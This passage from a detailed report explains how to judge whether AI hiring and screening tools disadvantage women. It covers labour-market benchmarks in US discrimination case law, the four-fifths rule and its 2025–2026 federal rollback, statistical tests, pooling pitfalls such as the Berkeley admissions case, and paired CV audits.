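| 5.7% (county only) | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 6.1% | 25 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 7.7% | 31 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 10.0% | 41 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 15.4% (city and county) | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |

Changing only the benchmark turns weak evidence into very strong evidence. Including a small part of the city is enough, because a benchmark just two percentage points above the county figure already puts the shortfall at three standard deviations. Justice Stevens, who dissented, noted that a third of the district's new teachers lived in the city when it hired them, and that some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10% Black. He thought fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers.

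The majority sent the case back to the trial court for more findings on how far the city's policy had changed the city's own staff, whether it had drawn teachers away from Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work elsewhere. Similar questions apply to any occupational share, because other employers' hiring produced the figure and some of the people it counts would never take the job on offer.

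The Supreme Court also separated the district's workforce, which was less than 2% Black, from its recent hires, because the workforce partly reflected decisions made before the law applied. An auditor of a hiring tool should likewise look at selections made since the employer adopted the tool. Justice Brennan pointed out that even the 5.7% benchmark did nothing to help the district. Its hiring fell 1.7 standard deviations short of that benchmark, which is weak evidence of discrimination but hardly evidence of fairness.

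### Whether applicant records are better evidence

Hazelwood's lawyers argued that the race of actual applicants would be stronger evidence than the composition of the labour market. The Court agreed that reliable applicant data would be "very relevant," but there was no clear record of applicants' race, so the labour market figure was partly a substitute for missing data. Justice White went further in an opinion printed with the Supreme Court's decision in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), suggesting that the government should perhaps have started with the applicant pool. He pointed to evidence that the district had hired Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones.

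*Dothard* shows why applicant records can mislead. Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that these rules together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.59. Alabama objected that nobody had shown the effect on people who had applied. The Court rejected the objection because women who knew they were too short might never have applied.

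An employer that advertises a questionable requirement can have the same problem. If a job posting demands ten years of unbroken experience, women who lack it may not apply, and the tool that enforces the requirement will then show an impact ratio near 1. Outside data are better evidence here than the employer's own records. The most useful figures are the percentages of women and of men who meet the requirement, while women's share of the occupation is only weak evidence of the problem.

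### Women in skilled jobs

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) applied the same distinction between skilled and unskilled work to women. Men held all 238 skilled craft jobs at a county transport agency in California. The agency chose Diane Joyce for a road dispatcher's post over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. Johnson sued because the agency had taken Joyce's sex into account under a voluntary affirmative action plan, but he lost.

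The majority held that an employer could consider sex as one factor in correcting a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job. It said the imbalance could be measured against the area's labour market or general population for jobs that need no special expertise, but should be measured against people in the labour force with the relevant qualifications for jobs that need special training. The agency hoped eventually to match women's share of the area's labour market, about 36%, but its 1982 goal for skilled crafts was only three women for 55 expected openings.

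The exact benchmark mattered less than in *Hazelwood* because the agency had no women in these 238 jobs. If women had been only 3% of qualified people, and each job had been filled by an independent draw from that pool, the chance of finding no women would have been about one in 1,400. That chance rises above one in 20 only if the benchmark is below about 1.3%. So a rough occupational share can be good enough when an employer has no women in a large number of jobs.

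*Johnson* addressed when an employer may favour a woman, not when a gap proves discrimination against women. Its authority is also less secure than it was. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on law, lists arguments that later Supreme Court decisions have undercut *Johnson*.

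### Qualified applicants and the cause of the gap

Of these cases, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) is the most similar to a dispute about a screening tool because it concerned disparate impact. At an Alaskan salmon company, most cannery workers were not white, while most workers in other, generally better-paid jobs were. A lower court had ruled that this contrast was enough to start a case. The Supreme Court disagreed because cannery workers were not necessarily qualified for the other jobs or interested in them. A claimant today could not prove that a tool for hiring developers is unfair by showing that the company's support staff is 60% women.

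The Court again held that the proper comparison is with the qualified population in the relevant labour market, and it accepted figures on otherwise qualified applicants as equally good evidence. If a shortage of qualified applicants explains a group's underrepresentation, and the employer didn't cause the shortage, the employer's selection methods have no disparate impact. An employer can't rely on this pipeline explanation if it deterred qualified people from applying.

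*Wards Cove* also requires the claimant to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, Congress reversed another part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept this requirement. A disparate impact case now has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
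3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A comparison with the occupation rarely gets a claimant through the first step, because it mixes the effects of recruitment and selection. An impact ratio calculated at the point where the tool ran comes much closer to what the statute demands. (The 1991 Act has an exception for processes whose parts can't be separated for analysis, which a claimant might use against a model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.)

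### What the four-fifths rule measures

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together. The version cited here, from the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to federal contractors. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so it doesn't use women's share of the workforce or the occupation.

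The rule has exceptions that could apply to both hypothetical employers. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged women from applying, so Employer B's ratio of 1.00 would not protect it if its advertisements put women off. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if a special recruitment programme made the pool of women atypical. Employer A could raise this point if it attracted 300 women through a campaign that reached many people without the required skills, but it would need evidence about the campaign and the applicants.

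If an employer has failed to keep the required records, the Guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact when the employer's share of women in the job is smaller than the share in the relevant labour market. The base rate is therefore a fallback, used against employers that can't produce selection rates.

The four-fifths rule alone does not decide a case. An employer that fails the rule can defend the practice as job-related, and a claimant can challenge a practice that passes, especially where the sample is large enough to make a small difference statistically significant. In 1988 a plurality of the Supreme Court described the rule as no more than a rule of thumb for courts. The Guidelines' more demanding requirement is *validation*, a study showing that a test or score measures something the job needs. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one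 type of validation study, which shows that scores correlate with job performance.

### Availability, a base-rate test for contractors

For decades, federal contractors also had to run a different test that compared workforce shares. Executive Order 11246, signed in 1965 and extended in 1967 to cover sex, required them to take affirmative action. Under the regulations, larger contractors grouped similar jobs and estimated women's *availability* for each group, meaning women's share of the qualified people the contractor could hire or promote.

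The estimate had two parts. One was women's share of people with the required skills in the area where the contractor could reasonably recruit, which usually came from census data on occupations. The other was women's share of the employees the contractor could promote, transfer or train. If these shares were 20% and 40%, and the contractor filled three-quarters of its vacancies from outside, availability would be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%.

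The contractor then compared this figure with its current staff. If 42 of its 200 developers were women, their share would be 21%, eight people short of the 50 expected at 25% availability. Contractors could use several tests to decide whether a shortfall called for action. Under the strictest test, any shortfall did. This contractor would pass the others, because 21% is more than 80% of 25% and the gap is only 1.3 standard deviations. A contractor that failed its chosen test had to set a placement goal at least equal to availability, but the regulations prohibited rigid quotas.

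The 80% test for availability divides one share by another, while the four-fifths rule divides one selection rate by another, so the two can give different answers for the same selection. If a pool is 20% women and a shortlist is 16% women, the ratio of the shares is exactly 0.80, but the impact ratio (women's selection rate divided by men's) is 0.76.

Availability was a better benchmark than a raw occupational share because it adjusted for location, skills and internal promotion. But it had the same main weakness, because its estimate of outside candidates was usually based on people who already held such jobs.

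President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on January 21, 2025, with Executive Order 14173. That July, the Labor Department proposed removing the regulations that implemented it (*Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, Federal Register, 2025). The proposal covers the affirmative action programmes, and the law firm Seyfarth notes that it also covers the contractors' copy of the Uniform Guidelines. Contractors can still calculate availability to look for problems, but the order that required them to set goals is no longer in force.

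### What has changed at the federal level

In April 2025 a second order, Executive Order 14281, aimed to end the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race.

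The opinion would make disparate impact cases much harder to win. Tests and other common selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Claimants would have to prove that the practice, and no outside factor, caused the gap, and that an alternative worked just as well, including on cost. On this view, Employer A's ratio of 0.58 would hardly help a claimant if the employer's tool had any plausible connection to the job.

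However, the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, citing *Teamsters* as an example. Its opinion weakens claims based on unequal selection rates, but comparisons with the labour market can still be used in pattern-or-practice cases, even though they reveal less about a particular tool.

Courts don't have to follow the opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that it lacks the force of law and that they can still face liability for disparate impact. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that private claimants may still sue and that Supreme Court precedent still binds the courts. The opinion is most useful as a guide to what federal agencies will do and what employers' lawyers will argue.

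Agencies have already begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. NT Lakis, another law firm, reports that the change took effect on July 31, 2026 and has limited practical impact on private employers.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines in two parts. According to Ogletree, an employment law firm, the agency's July 2026 agenda scheduled the withdrawal of the interpretive sections, which contain the four-fifths rule, for November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October. The agenda lists the record-keeping requirements separately, as a proposal that must first go out for public comment. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) stresses that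 existing duties continue until each new rule takes effect. Hsu (2026) writes in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC has also voted to end employers' annual reports on the sex and race of their workers.

The three-step test and the ban on treating applicants differently because of sex remain in Title VII whatever the EEOC does. Ogletree points out that withdrawing the Guidelines would also hurt employers, because the Guidelines gave them an accepted way to defend a test. Courts may still find the old validation principles persuasive. An employer that stops calculating selection rates because the four-fifths rule has gone would lose its best evidence about its own tool, and a claimant could still obtain the underlying records and calculate the rates.

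### Rules written for AI hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the impact ratio. For a tool that passes or rejects people, this is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.58 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

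Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates the fraction of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then takes the ratio of those fractions. This ratio can miss a disparity among the top-ranked applicants, who are the ones recruiters see. Suppose half of the 300 women and half of the 700 men who applied to A score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00, but the top 100 could still contain 20 women and 80 men. Women would then reach the top 100 at, again, 0.58 times the rate of men.

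State laws mostly prohibit discriminatory outcomes without specifying how to calculate them, and none of the four discussed here uses women's share of an occupation as the test of a fair tool. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to give notice that they are using it. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they treat an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence. Texas instead prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, under a law that took effect in January 2026, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it the following year, so employers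 there should check what currently applies.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't set women's share of an occupation as the benchmark. It classifies software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and the people employers will use it on. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties for hiring tools until December 2, 2027.

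An employer uses a screening tool on its applicants, so "representative" data should reflect them, though the word may sound like a reference to the share of women in the occupation. Training data that are 80% male could accurately represent an occupation and still contain too few women for the model to assess them reliably. A representative data set also doesn't ensure that the tool selects women and men at similar rates.

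Ordinary EU equality law prohibits a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification, and courts have usually assessed this by comparing rates. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The judges doubted that this difference was large enough to indicate discrimination, but they set no fixed threshold such as four-fifths.

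### What an employer can prove with an occupational share

An occupational share is most useful to an employer when someone compares its skilled workforce with the general population. Suppose 90 of a company's 500 software developers are women. That is 13 standard deviations below the number expected from women's 47% share of all employed people, but only about 1.1 below the number expected from their 20% share of developers. The second comparison is much closer to the right one under *Hazelwood* and *Johnson*, so a claimant would need other evidence, such as applicant records or testimony.

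Employer A's shortlist matches the share of women in the occupation, but that would not help it defend its tool, because a good overall result doesn't excuse a discriminatory stage. The Supreme Court held this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black candidates had passed Connecticut's written exam at 68% of white candidates' rate, but the state then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The state still had to justify the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed it. A woman whom A's tool rejected is in a similar position, even if other employers also have few women.

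A's better defence is that its tool selected qualified women and men at the same rate. This defence works only if A can justify the qualifications it used.

A claimant against Employer B could start with the occupational share, which predicts 20 women on B's shortlist of 100. The shortlist has 10, a shortfall of 2.5 standard deviations. B can respond with applicant records showing that it selected women and men at equal rates, although the claimant may reply that B rejected qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men. The claimant may also ask why only 10% of applicants were women. The occupational share can't answer that question, because using it as a benchmark assumes that women in the occupation were as available for the job and as interested in it as the men were. Employers can contest that assumption with evidence, as the retailer Sears did successfully in a case about commission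 sales jobs.

Adjusting the tool to close the gap could expose B to legal claims. To match the occupation's share of women, the tool would have to select men at 0.44 times the rate for women, and Title VII protects men too. Adding points for being a woman would also conflict with a provision of the 1991 Act that prohibits employers from adjusting test scores by sex. B could not use the occupational share as a defence to either claim.

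No statistic about the share of women can show that an employer treated a particular person fairly. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed an employer to offer the balance of its workforce as some evidence of its motives, but held that a balanced workforce doesn't excuse a specific act of discrimination. If a software developer believes that a hiring tool marked her down for attending a women's college, both she and an employer seeking to rebut her claim need evidence of how the tool would have scored the same application without the college listed.

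## Getting the figures and testing the gap

To compare Employer B's shortlist with the occupation, an auditor needs the occupation's share of women and a way to judge whether chance could explain the difference. The 20% used for B so far is a round number. A real figure depends on a survey, a job category and several adjustments, any of which can change the auditor's conclusion.

### Building a base rate for one job

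The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes its occupational shares from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. If *n* people in the survey work in an occupation and a share *p* of them are women, the standard error of that share is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

An occupation with 50,000 workers, about the smallest for which the Bureau prints percentages, supplies around 20 workers in a typical month. Households stay in the survey for several months, so a year's average rests on perhaps 60 different people. If 20% of them are women, the standard error is about 5 points, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. For software developers, who number about two million, the same rough calculation gives a margin of less than two points either way. (The real margins are somewhat wider, because the survey concentrates its interviews in selected areas.)

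Error in the benchmark weakens any test that uses it. B's shortlist of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations short of the 20% benchmark if that figure is exact. If it was estimated from a sample of only 60 people, the standard deviation rises from 4 women to √(4² + 5.2²), or about 6.5, and the shortfall drops to 1.5 standard deviations.

A national figure may also be wrong for the place where the employer recruits. For a city or region, the usual source is the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year. The Bureau has also combined five years of responses into special tables of occupation by sex and place, for use in employment discrimination work. Combining years makes the local samples larger but the figures older. The 2014–2018 edition describes, on average, the workforce of 2016. If the job is fully remote, the national figure may be better.

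Adjusting for seniority is harder because neither survey routinely records how long people have worked in their occupation. Auditors can use age instead, but this overstates the experience of women who took years out of work and of anyone who entered the occupation late. For a licensed job such as nursing, the state licensing board has a register of all licence holders, which has no sampling error but can include people who have retired or moved away.

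For graduate jobs, one source is the Department of Education, which collects data from colleges on the degrees they award by field and sex. Women have recently received between a fifth and a quarter of US bachelor's degrees in computer science. That is a reasonable guide to the share of women among new graduates available for a developer job, but it leaves out people who become programmers with a degree in mathematics or physics, or with no degree.

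The table applies some of these choices to B's developer job, keeping the shortlist at 10 women and 90 men. The two regional figures are invented, and the graduate figure is a round number.

| Comparison group | Women's share | B's shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All computer and mathematical occupations | 27.5% | 3.9 |
| Nine developers for every software tester | 23.3% | 3.2 |
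| New computer science graduates | 22% | 2.9 |
| Software developers, whole country | 20.3% | 2.6 |
| Software developers, B's region | 17% | 1.9 |
| The same, with at least ten years' experience | 14% | 1.2 |

Chance is a doubtful explanation for the gap when the shortlist is compared with any of the first four groups, but not with either of the last two. An auditor who picks the group after seeing the shortlist can therefore get either answer. It is much safer to choose the group beforehand, based on the job's actual requirements, and to write down the reasons. If B would hire someone with two years' experience, the last row is the wrong comparison.

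### Job titles and statistical categories

Someone has to match the job titles employers advertise to the occupational categories statisticians use. Gadhia and colleagues did this when they compared a language model's stories with the real workforce. They started with 284 titles from earlier research, narrowed them to 15, and mapped each one to a Bureau category. For "scientist" they used the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations.

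That group also contains psychologists, urban planners and laboratory technicians, whom few employers would consider for a chemist's job. A shortlist of 100 chemists that included 31 women would match women's 31.1% share of the field but fall 3.7 standard deviations below the broad group's 49.4%. The mapping is defensible for a fictional scientist, who could be of any kind, but for a real vacancy it could lead to a false accusation of bias.

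Hiring records often don't map positions to occupations, even roughly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications that one vendor's models had screened, and about half were for positions with no code from the standard US classification of occupations. To compare those positions with a base rate, an auditor would have to read each one's title or description and assign it a category.

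### The end of the federal workforce reports

Until now, the federal government has also collected workforce figures directly from employers. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have filed an annual report, the EEO-1, with the EEOC. The report gives the number of employees in each broad job category by sex and by race or ethnicity. The EEOC published totals from these reports, and some companies published their own.

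On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the EEO-1 and similar reports from unions, state and local governments and schools. Hsu reports that on December 8 it voted two to one to end the EEO-1.

The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2026) estimates that about 110,000 private employers file the report. It argues that collecting such data without any allegation of discrimination may be unconstitutional, and that employers might discriminate to correct an imbalance. An EEOC press release (2026) says the report costs employers almost $275 million a year. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, told Hsu that some companies had given managers financial incentives to hit diversity targets.

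Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, thinks it will make discrimination harder to prove. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, describes the data as a quick way to decide which employers to investigate. Both sides could be right, since investigators can use the figures to choose where to look, and the same figures can lead managers to hire by quota.

The proposed rule also warns that an employer whose workforce shows no imbalance might wrongly conclude that it has complied with the law. Employer A could easily make that mistake.

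The loss has a limited effect on testing hiring tools. The EEO-1 covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from it. Its categories were also very broad. "Professionals", for example, included software developers, accountants and nurses. The report was more useful for comparing a company's workforce with others in its industry and area, which outsiders will now find harder.

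Several sources can replace part of it:

- The household surveys still provide base rates, because they don't depend on employers' reports.
- Some states and cities collect their own figures. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York City. Illinois has relied on the federal form, so it may need to change its rules.
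- The EEOC can still demand an employer's records when it investigates a complaint.
- Employers can keep using their own applicant records, which are better than the EEO-1 for judging a tool.

The Uniform Guidelines impose a separate duty to keep demographic records. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted in July that the proposal did not affect this duty. It matters more to an auditor than the EEO-1 did, and the EEOC plans to revisit it too.

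### Testing the two employers

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a gap is "statistically significant" if chance would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of more than about 1.96 standard deviations.

For Employer A, the natural comparison is with its own applicants. Imagine drawing 100 names blindly from its 300 women and 700 men. On average, 30 of the names would be women's. Because the same person can't be drawn twice, the count follows the *hypergeometric* distribution, whose standard deviation is

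√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 900/999) = 4.35

The fraction 900/999 adjusts for drawing a tenth of the pool without putting anyone back. The shortlist from A had 20 women, ten fewer than expected. The standard deviation is 4.35, so the shortfall is 10/4.35, or 2.3 standard deviations. A random draw would produce 20 or fewer women about once in 80 tries.

To compare Employer B's shortlist with the occupation, we treat each place as an independent draw from a very large group that is 20% women. The number of women then follows the *binomial* distribution, with a standard deviation of 4 by the formula used in *Hazelwood*. B's 10 women are 2.5 standard deviations below the expected 20, and a shortfall at least this large would happen by chance about once in 175 tries.

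Both results are significant, B's slightly more so, but they support different conclusions. A's result is evidence that its tool's choices depended on sex or something related to sex. B's result is evidence that its shortlist is not a random sample of the occupation, but there was no reason to expect one, since B's tool could choose only from people who had applied.

The next table adds tests against two other groups, using the invented qualification counts from earlier (150 women and 600 men at A, and 40 women and 180 men at B).

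| What the auditor compares | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist with all applicants | −2.3 | 0 |
| Shortlist with qualified applicants | 0 | −2.9 |
| Shortlist with the occupation | 0 | −2.5 |
| Applicants with the occupation | +7.9 | −7.9 |

The last row shows where B's share of women fell below the occupation's. If its 1,000 applicants had been a random sample of the occupation, about 200 would have been women, with a standard deviation of 12.6, but B had only 100. Testing the applicants gives far stronger evidence than testing the shortlist, because there are ten times as many applicants, and it also identifies the stage where the gap arose.

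The second row reverses the first because A's tool selected qualified women and men at the same rate and B's did not. A significant result means that chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from a biased tool, a difference in qualifications or a badly chosen requirement.

### Small samples and the limits of a ratio

The four-fifths rule needs a significance test alongside it, because an impact ratio doesn't reflect the number of people involved. The table keeps A's ratio at 0.58 and changes only the number of applicants. In each case women are 30% of applicants and the tool shortlists a tenth of them. The last column gives the chance that a tool ignoring sex would still have an impact ratio below 0.8 for women.

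| Applicants | Women shortlisted | Expected | Shortfall in standard deviations | Chance that a blind draw fails the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 2.3 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 7.3 | Below 0.1% |

With 100 applicants, one more woman on the shortlist would have raised the ratio from 0.58 to 1.00. Chance will regularly make an employer with a few small vacancies fail the rule, and it can also let an employer with a biased tool pass. At A's proportions, a ratio of 0.58 becomes statistically significant only with about 730 applicants.

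A confidence interval is often more informative than a pass or fail. For A, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.36 to 0.93, so the data suggest a real disadvantage for women but don't establish that the ratio is below four-fifths. For B, whose ratio is exactly 1.00, the interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.86. B's tool could be selecting women at little more than half the rate of men or at nearly twice the rate, so an employer that reports "no significant difference" from a sample like this has learned very little.

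Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 30,000 women and 70,000 men, selection rates of 9.5% and 10.2% differ by 3.4 standard deviations, although the impact ratio is 0.93. The gap is almost certainly real, but whether it is big enough to matter is a separate judgement.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts people who pass or people who fail. If a basic screen passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.91, but the screen rejects women ten times as often as men. The auditor should look at the rejection rates too when a screen is lenient.

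### Pooling a vendor's results

An auditor with small samples can pool applicants from different jobs to get a larger sample, but pooling can hide what happened in each job.

Bommasani and colleagues studied applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, dated from December 2018 to December 2022. All had gone through pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because employers with thousands of applicants rarely review people the model did not recommend.

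Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio was therefore 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had also found nothing that failed the rule. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, and they excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. By this standard, 10.6% of the positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

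Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how this can happen. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the total. (The summary gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. In the paper it is a share of their applications, and the share of applicants is higher, at 31%.)

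Testing hundreds of positions produces false alarms, because about one test in 20 will be significant even if every model is fair. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. It aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, they would have flagged 17.6% of positions as disadvantaging Black applicants. A vendor checking all its clients needs this correction, unlike an employer checking its one position.

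The headline findings concern race. For gender, the study found much less:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 | 1.75% | 0.56% |
| Men | 1 | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| White women | 3 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Asian women | 57 | 6.70% | 19.6% |
| Black women | 56 | 8.48% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 71 | 9.67% | 35.4% |

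The models recommended women 55.1% of the time and men 55.7% of the time. When the results are split by position, women have a few more problems than men, but nothing like the racial pattern. Black and Asian women fared far worse than women as a whole, so an audit that tests only sex would miss most of their disadvantage. Their results resemble those of Black and Asian men, which suggests that race accounts for most of the difference.

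Several limitations make it hard to generalise from the reassuring result for women. The vendor tried to remove adverse impact from its models before using them, and another vendor may not. Gender was missing for 52% of applicants. A low ratio is also less likely when a screen recommends more than half of applicants than when it shortlists the top 10%. The researchers had no independent measure of who could do the jobs, so they could compare selection rates but not how qualified candidates fared.

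Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact position by position. They note that New York City's guidance on its bias audit law appears to combine a vendor's results across positions and even employers. An employer that relies on such an audit could see an acceptable ratio that describes other companies' jobs rather than its own.

### Berkeley's graduate admissions

The opposite error occurs when pooling creates a gap, and the classic example is the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, its graduate programmes admitted 44.3% of the 8,442 men who applied and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. The impact ratio was 0.78, and with so many applicants, chance could not explain the gap.

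Peter Bickel, a statistician at Berkeley, and two colleagues looked for the departments responsible, and published their results in *Science* in 1975. Each department made its own admissions decisions. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. The six largest departments, which the researchers' data identify only by letter, show how this fits with the total:

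| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 1.33 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 1.08 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 0.92 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 1.06 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 0.86 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 1.19 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 0.68 |

No department has a ratio below 0.8, but the ratio for all six together is 0.68. About half of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Most women applied to the other four, which rejected most applicants of either sex. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, and each department had admitted women at the rate it actually did, about 52% of women would have got in.

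Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A group's pooled selection rate is the average of its rates in each department, weighted by how many of its members applied there. Pooled rates therefore reflect both the selection decisions and the applicants' choices of where to apply. The same pattern can appear when a hiring tool covers some jobs that are easy to get and others that are hard to get.

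An auditor can combine the evidence from several jobs without combining the applicants. The method, known as the *Mantel–Haenszel test*, takes three steps:

1. Within each job, calculate how many women a blind draw from that job's applicants would select.
2. Add up the differences between the actual and expected numbers.
3. Divide the total by the square root of the summed variances.

Treating Berkeley's six departments as a single pool gives an expected total of 712 women admitted. The actual total was 557, which is 9.6 standard deviations lower. Calculating the expected number for each department and adding the results gives 542, so women did slightly better than expected, by 1.2 standard deviations.

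The same method helps employers with many small vacancies. Suppose a company fills 40 posts, each with 5 women and 20 men applying, and hires 3 women in total. One hire is too few to test any post on its own, but the expected total across all 40 is 8 women, and the shortfall of 5 is 2.0 standard deviations. Because the method adds up differences, a shortfall of women in one job can be hidden by a surplus in another, so the auditor should also check the larger jobs individually.

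Splitting the data is appropriate only when the categories are not themselves part of the unfairness. At Berkeley, applicants chose their departments before anyone assessed them. But if a hiring tool sorts applicants into "junior" and "senior" tracks and places capable women in the junior one, each track could have an impact ratio of 1.00 even though the sorting disadvantaged women. In that case the pooled figure is the better one to test, and the auditor should split applicants only by the job they applied for.

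## Testing whether the screening model treats women and men alike

To test whether a tool treats otherwise identical applications from women and men differently, an auditor can give it one CV twice, changing only the signal of the applicant's gender, and compare the results. Applicant counts can't show this. When researchers send such matched applications to human employers, they call it a *correspondence experiment*. The test is much easier to run on software, because an auditor can submit thousands of pairs in an afternoon.

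In a paired test, the fair result is no difference between the two copies, for plumbers and nurses alike. The calculation doesn't use the share of women in the occupation. If a tool gives a woman a lower score than a man with the same CV, that is unfair even if women hold only 3% of the jobs in that occupation.

### How a paired test works

Suppose Employer A takes 400 CVs from past applicants and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's. It runs all 800 copies through its tool with the usual cut-off. These invented results show how many CVs passed in each version:

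| | Passes as a woman's | Fails as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| Passes as a man's | 70 | 30 |
| Fails as a man's | 12 | 288 |

The tool gave 358 of the CVs the same result in both versions. The other 42 passed in only one version, 30 as a man's and 12 as a woman's. If the tool favoured neither sex, about 21 of those 42 would pass only as a man's, with a standard deviation of √42/2, or 3.2. Thirty is 2.8 standard deviations above 21, so chance is a poor explanation.

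Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The tool passed 25% of the men's copies and 20.5% of the women's. If the copies had been the CVs of 800 different people, differences between those people would have added noise, and the gap would have been only 1.5 standard deviations. The impact ratio is 0.82, which meets the four-fifths rule, even though the paired results are good evidence of unequal treatment.

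Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit in which impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Prasanna Tambe and his colleagues therefore changed the names and pronouns in CVs and interview transcripts and measured how the models' responses changed.

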